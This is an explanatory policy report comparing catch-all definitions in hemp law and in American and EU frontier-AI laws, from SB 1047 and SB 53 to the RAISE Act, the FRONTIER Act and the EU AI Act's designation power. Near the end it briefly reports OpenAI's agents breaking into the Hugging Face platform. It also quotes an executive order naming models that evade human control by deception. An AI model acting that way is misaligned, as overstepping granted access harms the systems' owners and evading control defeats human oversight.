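The DEA tried to close the gap by interpreting the law to mean that any form of THC that does not occur naturally in the plant is synthetic and therefore illegal. The UNC School of Government describes this rule as appealingly clear, but federal courts found no such distinction in the statute. In May 2026 the agency tried again with a rule that treated hemp-derived HHC, which is THC with extra hydrogen atoms, as a Schedule I drug. Hemp companies challenged the rule in a *Petition for Review* (2026), and the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 2 December (Angell, 2026, *The Synthetic Cannabis Compound HHC Is Federally Legal Hemp, Federal Court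 Rules*).

By then Congress had passed a new definition of hemp, to take effect in stages, as part of the law that ended a government shutdown in November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Issues for Congress* (2026) describes three main changes. Once the definition is fully in force, the 0.3% limit will apply to all forms of THC together, including THCA, not just delta-9 THC. Products will no longer count as hemp if they contain cannabinoids that the plant cannot make, or that a manufacturer made outside the plant. A finished product may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams per container of THC and any other cannabinoids with "similar effects".

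| Product | Under the 2018 definition | Under the 2025 law, once fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| 4-gram gummy with 10 mg of delta-9 THC | Hemp, at 0.25% | Excluded, as over 0.4 mg |
| Delta-8 THC made from CBD | Hemp, according to federal appeals courts | Excluded, as made outside the plant |
| Flower rich in THCA | Sold as hemp | Excluded, as THCA counts towards the limit |
| HHC made from CBD | Hemp, according to the Fourth Circuit | Excluded, as made outside the plant |

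Most products on sale already fail one of the exact tests, so the phrase about similar effects is mainly for future products. For example, a grower might breed plants rich in an intoxicating cannabinoid that is not a form of THC. The clause covers cannabinoids that have similar effects "or are marketed to have" them, so a seller who advertises a high cannot avoid the clause by denying that the product causes one.

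Under the clause, the health secretary determines which effects count, and the law gave the FDA 90 days to publish a list of cannabinoids that have them. *FDA Is 9 Months Late In Publishing Legally Mandated Hemp Guidance* (Angell, 2026) reports that the agency had still not done so nine months after the deadline. Until it does, a company with a new cannabinoid can argue that nobody has determined whether its effects count. The HALT Act prevents that argument for fentanyls by making its list optional.

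Only part of the law is in force. The ban on cannabinoids that the plant cannot make began on 12 November 2026, and NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026) names HHC and the compound THC-O as the ban's targets. Congress voted in September to delay the rest of the law, including the clause on similar effects, until 11 December. *THC gummies and drinks are days away from a federal ban* (Snider, 2026) reported on 5 December that the limits would take effect on 11 December unless Congress intervened.

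The hemp industry wants the THC limits delayed. Reed (2026), *THC ban takes effect in days*, reports a claim by the industry's main lobby group that the limits would eliminate 95% of hemp cannabinoid products. Fourteen Republican senators have urged President Trump to oppose any further delay. An opponent of legalisation calls the 2018 wording "a drafting error". A bipartisan Senate bill would raise the THC limit to 1%, keep the restrictions on synthetic cannabinoids and set a minimum age of 21.

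It is too early to measure the effect on sales, and much will depend on the states. Some began their own bans early, according to *Some states get a head start on upcoming federal hemp ban* (Morris, 2026). Federal appeals courts had already let several state restrictions stand, according to the National Law Review. But Wisconsin's definition still counts only delta-9 THC (Wisconsin Legislature, 2026), and Minnesota intends to keep allowing low-dose drinks and gummies. In July, the head of Minnesota's cannabis agency said the federal government had not told states how it would enforce the law. Marijuana shops have operated openly for years in states that license them, although federal law plainly bans what they sell.

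## What catch-all wording have American AI bills contained, and what became of it?

Congress based its 2018 definition of hemp on one number, and manufacturers built an industry on products the definition missed. American AI laws and bills also depend mostly on one number, usually 10^26 operations of training compute. Some drafters expected later models to match the regulated ones with less compute, so they added wording to cover such models. Politicians removed nearly all of that wording, usually before any developer had to comply.

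### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways, and *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reproduces both definitions. The broader one covered any large model that performed very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks that seriously endangered national security, the economy or public health. It introduced three examples with "such as", which left room for dangers the order didn't list. The examples were making it much easier for non-experts to build or use weapons like chemical or nuclear ones, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. Developers could not escape the definition by adding safeguards against misuse.

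Even this definition set a numerical threshold, requiring a model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters". Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and distillation usually produces a model with fewer of them. The definition would not have covered a dangerous model with eight billion parameters.

The order's reporting duties used the second definition, which was temporary. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, the duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The department could set any conditions it thought best, a wider power than most later bills have offered. In September 2024 it proposed to keep 10^26.

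President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished its rule, and no company's duty to report ever depended on the broad definition. His replacement order described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation.

### How "or" became "and" in California

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have put a catch-all for AI models into a statute. The version the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it met either of two tests. The first was training with more than 10^26 operations. The second was training with enough computing power that, compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance". The bill would have measured performance by the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers commonly use to compare the best general-purpose models.

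This was a fairly careful similarity clause. Like the UN's 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction, it named the property to compare. It also fixed the date of the comparison, so that the standard developers had to meet would not keep changing. According to *Legal Considerations*, the clause was meant to "future-proof" the bill against better training methods, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability.

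The fixed date was also the clause's main weakness. Performance that only the richest laboratories could reach in 2024 would be ordinary a few years later, and the clause would then have covered models from startups and universities. That wider coverage is a defect if the danger lies mainly in abilities that society has not had time to prepare for, because the law then only needs to cover the newest models. But if a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous in any year, the law should keep covering such models when they become cheap.

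The wording had smaller problems too. No publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations when the Senate voted, so a developer would have had to estimate the performance of a model that did not yet exist. The clause also depended on the performance one would expect from a given quantity of computing power. A company that reached the same performance by distilling a stronger model could have argued that no one would have expected it from the computing power alone.

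These uncertainties mattered to developers because the bill would have required them to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047 also placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

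Technology companies and investors argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly that summer. The final text had no performance test. The bill now covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. Wiener presented the cost floor as protection for startups.

The final text joined its tests with "and" instead of the May text's "or", so the second test could only remove models from the bill's coverage, where before it could only add them. This made no immediate difference to models above 10^26 operations, because training one already cost more than $100 million in 2024. The difference would have grown as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations had cost exactly $100 million and prices had then halved, a developer could have used up to 2 × 10^26 operations and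 stayed outside the bill.

The table applies both texts to three imaginary models, each trained from scratch.

| Model | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million | Covered | Covered |
| 3 × 10^26 operations, costing $80 million after prices fall | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, costing $20 million, with the performance expected of a 10^26 model in 2024 | Covered | Not covered |

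The final text did cover models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset both compute thresholds, but only a new statute could have changed the cost floors. Even if the agency had cut the main threshold to 10^24 operations, the third model in the table would have stayed outside the law.

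Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025), he asked for a framework that "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. The deleted clause would have met part of this objection, because it covered smaller models with strong general performance. It would have missed a model that was good only at a narrow task such as designing viruses.

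### What California removed from SB 53

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill that mainly requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It never had a performance test like SB 1047's, but two provisions in the July 2025 text that Bennett analyses would have kept the law from depending entirely on each model's compute.

One of them placed duties on companies rather than individual models, much as the US Entity List places restrictions on companies. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained at least one foundation model, meaning a broad, general-purpose AI model, with more than 10^26 operations. Its duties extended to its other foundation models, whatever their size, so the bill would have covered a small distilled model from a leading laboratory. The company could leave a model out of its safety protocol on the ground that the model posed no material catastrophic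 risk, but it had to explain how it made such exclusions. A weakness of this approach is that a newcomer who never trained a large model would have had no duties.

The other provision would have let the attorney general, from 2027, redefine "large developer" by regulation and review the definition every year. The attorney general could have changed the threshold or replaced training compute with a better measure. The text required the attorney general to consider practical matters, such as whether developers could tell before training that the law would apply to them and whether outsiders could check.

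However, the power extended only to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the attorney general decided that a poorer or less advanced developer might create substantial catastrophic risk, the only remedy was to send the Legislature a report with a proposal.

Legislators had removed both provisions by early September. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists them among the changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". It also lists the removal of independent audits and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it.

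The industry reasonably complained about the wider text, since a large company may release dozens of small models a year and would have had to publish a report on each. But removing the provision altogether was a crude answer, because some small models are nearly as capable as the large ones used to produce them. The law retains a trace of the older approach by encouraging, but not requiring, developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold.

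Newsom signed SB 53 that September. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards success at tasks) or other material modifications by the developer. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and another 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune is therefore covered, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Without this rule, a developer could have stayed under the threshold by calling the later work something other than training.

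The counting rule does much less to cover distillation. A distilled model is normally a new model with its own training run, and the rule, on an ordinary reading, does not count the computing used to train its teacher. So OpenAI or Google could train a small model on the outputs of a covered one, and the small model would fall outside the law's definition. A startup that makes minor changes to someone else's large model also seems not to be covered, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

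California's Department of Technology must still recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how the Legislature should update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself. The expert group whose report SB 53 was meant to implement had advised policymakers to keep some means of changing both the numbers and the measures themselves, and an annual recommendation is a weak form of that. One advantage is that an elected legislature decides who must obey the law. *Legal Considerations* also points out that companies have fewer grounds for challenging a statutory definition in court than one written by an agency. But the industry groups that weakened the definition in 2025 can lobby just as hard against a bill to strengthen it.

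Any sharp threshold also treats very similar companies differently. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers worry SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff". The law has two such thresholds. A developer that crosses 10^26 operations must publish basic information about its models, and one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue must write and follow a full safety framework.

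### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, explicitly covered distillation. Its main definition of a frontier model, like the one in the final version of SB 1047, required more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. A second part added models produced by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. That threshold was low; DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million.

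The clause was narrower than it looked, because the Act's duties applied only to "large developers", defined as those that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer, so the duties would not have applied to it. The clause would mainly have covered the smaller models that leading laboratories make from their own large ones. Covering those models was still worthwhile, because they have many users.

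Its wording also gave developers ways around it. It defined distillation as training a smaller model on a larger one or its output, which left out a copy as large as the original. The larger model also had to be a frontier model under the main definition, so a model distilled from another distilled model did not count. Naming a technique has the same weakness as naming a drug, because people can switch to one the law doesn't name. The American export control on satellite-image software covered only one type of neural network, and New York's clause would similarly have missed any new low-cost way of copying models.

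Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it, and the amendments became law in March 2026. They replaced New York's definitions with ones modelled on California's, which removed both the distillation clause and the cost floor. Hochul said she wanted a common standard for the two states. Technology companies had long objected to following different rules in different states, which is a reasonable argument for uniform definitions but not for choosing the one without distillation. The amended law does not take effect until January 2027, so no developer ever had to work out whether the clause applied to its models.

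Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, and all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Judging by a comparison in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, none of them requires a minimum revenue for a company to count as a "frontier developer". That matters because the developer of an unforeseen model may have hardly any revenue.

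### Bills in Congress and the one-way threshold

Members of Congress have mostly copied the states' number and argued about who may change it. A 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal covered any AI system that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president, just as an ordinary bill does, so the secretary could have done little more than suggest changes.

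In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it covered only developers with a certain amount of revenue. A commentary on the bills, *Congress moves at tech pace*, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and raised billions of dollars for a laboratory that had no product to sell. A company like that could have trained a frontier model without having any obligations under the draft.

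The two members narrowed the loophole with the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The text introduced in July, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. Its rule for counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is almost word for word California's. Heavier duties, including a safety framework and annual audits, apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that has both spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore still avoid those duties, even if it had spent $10 billion.

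Under the bill, a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, "may by regulation increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but has no power to reduce them. At least once every two years, the official would have to review the thresholds, decide "whether an increase is warranted" and publish the reasons. A change could not take effect for another 180 days.

This fits badly with the standard the official must apply. The thresholds are supposed to "encompass the artificial intelligence models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest, taking account of "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because 10^26 operations become cheaper and more ordinary companies cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because a developer can build an equally capable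 model with fewer operations. If the official found in 2028 that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations posed a catastrophic risk, the bill's standard would call for covering them, but the official would have to ask Congress for a new law.

An increase might also be hard to undo. An official who regretted raising the threshold to 10^27 could try to repeal the regulation, which would restore the original 10^26. But a company could argue in court that the repeal is in effect a reduction.

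The sponsors wanted to protect small companies. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the official's rulemaking authority as "narrow". In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the sponsors praise the bill for tying its coverage to large investments in AI, which lets "smaller innovators" build technology instead of dealing with red tape. An official who can only raise the bill's threshold cannot later extend the law to a startup that Congress left out. Experience with export controls on computers also seems to support this restriction, since officials had to raise the limit repeatedly and had little reason to lower it.

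But that experience is a poor guide to AI models, because a training threshold can become too narrow as well as too wide, and the FRONTIER Act provides for only one of these errors. A better way to protect startups would be to let the official raise or lower the compute threshold while keeping the spending test for the heavier duties.

Other parts of the July text allow for technological change. Organisations that want a licence to audit the largest developers would have to explain how their methods will keep pace with new models, and the official would have to provide for revoking a licence if technology makes an auditor's methods obsolete. The official would also review the rules for safety frameworks every year. The rules could therefore change freely in content but could only shrink in coverage.

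### Anthropic's draft and the December proposals

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American number. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, questioned whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

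Sacks had a point about the number. If 10^26 operations cost a little over $100 million in 2024, then 10^25 cost a little over $10 million, which many startups can raise, and the price has been falling. A low threshold covers more of the efficient models that a higher one misses, but it also covers many harmless ones, and more of them each year if nobody can adjust it.

Other critics thought the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it "remarkably rigid" because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, leaving Congress as the only route to stronger rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said a law overriding state safety rules should at least create a federal system "that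 can evolve in time". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

By early December 2026, three newer proposals were competing in Congress. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to his announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, it targets the "most advanced" and "most dangerous" AI development. The third was a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

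All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting officials limit the growth of capabilities or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Those inputs could include computing power, data or the use of AI to do AI research, so the provision would remain useful if computing power became a poor measure of progress.

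*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes". The announcement does not give the definition of a frontier model or say who could change it, and Beyer was still inviting comments on the text. The definition will matter at least as much as a regulator's power to write new safety standards, because those standards can address an unexpected danger only in models that the law covers.

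All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, so a state could cover models that a federal threshold missed. California and New York both had wording that would have covered some of those models, but both removed it.

The table compares the main texts, including wording that drafters later deleted.

| Text | Main test | Wording that went further | Who could change the test | Outcome |
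|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 operations, as a placeholder | Separate definition based on dangerous abilities | Commerce Department, in either direction | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million | "Similar or greater performance", deleted before passage | State agency from 2027, for compute only | Vetoed in September 2024 |
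| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | 10^26 operations | None | Congress, on the energy secretary's proposal | Not enacted |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, including later training | Large developers' smaller models, deleted before passage | Legislature, with yearly advice | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26 operations and $100 million | Distilled models costing over $5 million | Legislature | Rewritten in March 2026 on California's model |
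| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | 10^26 operations, including later training | None | Commerce official, upwards only | Not enacted; Trahan has a revised version |

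## How does the EU AI Act cover models below its compute threshold?

The European Union kept the kind of catch-all wording that California and New York removed. Its AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable. A model below that threshold can fall under the same rules if it performs as well as the leading models, or if the European Commission decides it is equivalent to them.

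The Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", which can perform a wide range of tasks competently. Companies that offer one in the EU must document it, summarise its training data publicly and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open-source models. If the model also poses "systemic risk", the company must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. National authorities enforce much of the Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules on models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. It does so through its AI Office.

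### How the Act classifies a model

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This is a similarity clause that compares a model with whichever models currently lead, whereas California's SB 1047 would have used the models of a fixed year. The moving standard keeps ordinary models out of the strict rules as they improve, but a dangerous model may stop qualifying once better ones exist.

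Articles 51 and 52 turn the definition into a procedure:

1. Before the main training run, the developer estimates how much computing the model will need. If the total will exceed 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model will have high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. The developer may argue in the notification that this particular model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.
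3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The stricter duties apply while it decides.
4. The Commission may also designate a model that has not crossed the threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.
5. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again every six months, but must offer new reasons.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will judge a rebuttal. The developer must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on safeguards, because a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are meant to control. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a rebuttal should become easier for a model just above 10^25 as the leading developers use more computing power. This lets the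 Commission adjust for growth in computing power one model at a time, without changing the threshold.

It is harder to correct the opposite error, in which a highly capable model falls below the compute threshold. Article 51 of the Act makes capability the test and treats compute only as evidence of it, so a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations that matched the best models would in principle come under the strict rules automatically. But under the Commission's guidelines, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify until the Commission adopts other measures, such as benchmarks. The developer might therefore never report the model, leaving the AI Office to discover it.

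### The power to designate a model

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. These are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark performance, autonomy, the tools the model can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

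This designation power is broader than any catch-all in the American bills. It does not depend on how a developer made the model, so it covers distillation and methods not yet invented. It also lets the European Commission consider abilities that training compute measures poorly. The Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Both matter most for AI agents, which act on other computer systems instead of just answering questions.

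It is less certain whether popularity alone would be enough to classify a model as posing a systemic risk. Article 51 covers models with equivalent capabilities "or" an equivalent impact, and Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats wide reach as a separate ground. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a company with a popular but mediocre model could argue that its model cannot pose one.

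The annex also gives no weights or minimum scores, so a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. This uncertainty has milder consequences than under the American Analogue Act, because the stricter duties start only when the Commission informs the company. It is less fair to developers whose models qualify automatically by matching the leading models, because their duties begin before anyone has told them.

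Critics also object that the companies have too much influence over the terms. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means, and that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. This complaint is fair for safety testing, where developers choose many of the methods, but less convincing for classification, because the Commission can change the compute threshold, add benchmarks and rewrite the annex.

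The Commission defended flexible definitions in its guidelines, arguing that it was not feasible to list precisely the abilities that make a model general-purpose, and that the level of high-impact capabilities should change as models improve. Those are good reasons not to fix a permanent score, but the Commission could still publish a provisional one and revise it each year.

### What the 2025 guidelines count

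The July 2025 guidelines are the Commission's own reading of the Act. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission's indicator that a model is general-purpose is training with more than 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate text, speech, images or video. An earlier draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the example models below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

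The guidelines allow for the indicator being wrong in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because it does one narrow job. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

Developers can estimate training compute from their hardware or from the model's design. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

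6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold, yet it performed comparably to leading models on many benchmarks when it appeared in late 2024. The Act needs a power to designate models like this as posing systemic risk even though they fall below the threshold.

Recital 111 requires developers to add up the computing for everything meant to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Counting synthetic data generation covers a small part of the computing behind distillation. Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a smaller model. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4% of the threshold. The recital does not mention the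 far larger amount of computing used to train the teacher.

The guidelines go further when a company distils its own model, treating everything the developer does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. They list distillation among the techniques that make a narrower definition difficult. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reads this to mean that smaller variants still count as general-purpose models if the larger one did. By the same logic, a small model that OpenAI distilled from a large one would inherit its systemic-risk classification. Covering such models was the main use of New York's deleted clause.

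A laboratory could argue that a small model trained from scratch on another model's outputs is a new model because it had its own main training run. The guidelines expressly mention distillation, which weakens that argument, but a court would not have to follow the guidelines. The guidelines also cover only work by the original developer or on its behalf. If a rival collects a model's answers through its public service and trains a separate model on them, the rival has not modified the original. If the rival's model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, the Commission would have to show that it was as capable as the leading models, or designate it.

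### Modifying someone else's model

The Act does not specify when a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible for the result. The Commission considers the company responsible if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

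Suppose a laboratory trained a systemic-risk model with 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The limit for further training by another company is a third of that, or 8 × 10^24. A startup that trains the model further with 5 × 10^24 operations takes on no new duties as a provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for a model. If it used 9 × 10^24, it would become the provider of a new systemic-risk model and would have to notify the Commission.

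If the laboratory keeps its figure secret and the startup cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

| Startup's training compute | Original figure known (limit 8 × 10^24) | Original figure unknown (limit 3.3 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 | Not a provider | Provider |
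| 9 × 10^24 | Provider | Provider |

So whether the same work makes the startup a provider can depend on what the laboratory has disclosed. The Commission chose a ratio because training a large model on new data takes more computing than training a small one on the same data. A fixed number would have been stricter on those who modify large models.

The ratio misses some important changes, such as the removal of a model's safeguards, which can take very little computing. The Commission could still treat that as a significant change in systemic risk, since the ratio is only an indicator, but a company relying on the number would not expect it. There also seems to be a gap just below the main threshold. If a laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and a startup adds 2 × 10^24, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold. But the laboratory never crossed it, and the startup used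 only 22% of the original amount, which is less than one-third. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and called it "primarily forward-looking".

### The record to December 2026

The rules on models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market when the rules took effect into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It did not change the enforcement date for models. The official text of Article 51, updated to 27 July 2026, still has the original threshold and designation power.

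The Commission does not appear to have used that power on any model below the threshold. It has not announced a successful rebuttal or proposed a different threshold. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* confirms that the AI Office has received information from developers since 2025, but does not give the number of notifications. *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, but it does not seem to have done so. Without the list, outsiders can't check how the Commission has classified efficient models like DeepSeek's.

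The Commission has not publicly explained why it has designated no model. One possible reason is that it prefers to begin with technical discussions with developers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and reserves formal powers for cases where they fail. Most of the relevant companies have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the Act, though Meta refused.

Limited staff is another likely reason. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) adds that Brussels competes with industry for AI specialists and that firm action against American companies risks a reaction from Washington. Designating a borderline model would require evidence, and an office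 of this size may prefer to gather evidence about the most powerful models instead.

The AI Office has started to collect such evidence. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. The requests went to more than 30 companies, mainly ones not already in informal contact with the office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The office could therefore plausibly use the requests to find a capable model whose developer had no duty to notify. Companies can be fined for false or incomplete answers.

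Some politicians want the Commission to move faster. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. In September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could restrict or even recall models. Designation would probably have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's leading models are almost certainly far above the threshold of 10^25 operations.

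The Commission may eventually have to change the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of euros, and the price has been falling. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and hardware. Unlike the official in the American FRONTIER Act, the Commission may raise or lower the threshold, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a change within three months. The European Commission (2025) has commissioned expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds. If it raises the threshold to release ordinary models from the strict rules, a larger number of efficient models will also fall below it, and the Commission will need its designation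 power more often.

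## Have AI models outgrown the compute thresholds?

As AI improves, a fixed compute threshold can cover models that are no longer remarkable and miss strong models. Both have happened, but missing strong models is the bigger problem for the American laws.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Most public figures on training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 publicly known models from a dozen developers at or above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and 22 more that might be above it. Only xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above the American threshold of 10^26.

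Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure ranges from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Epoch counts only models that involve a new training run, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a further-trained V3, as one model. A law that treated each released version as a separate model would cover more. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

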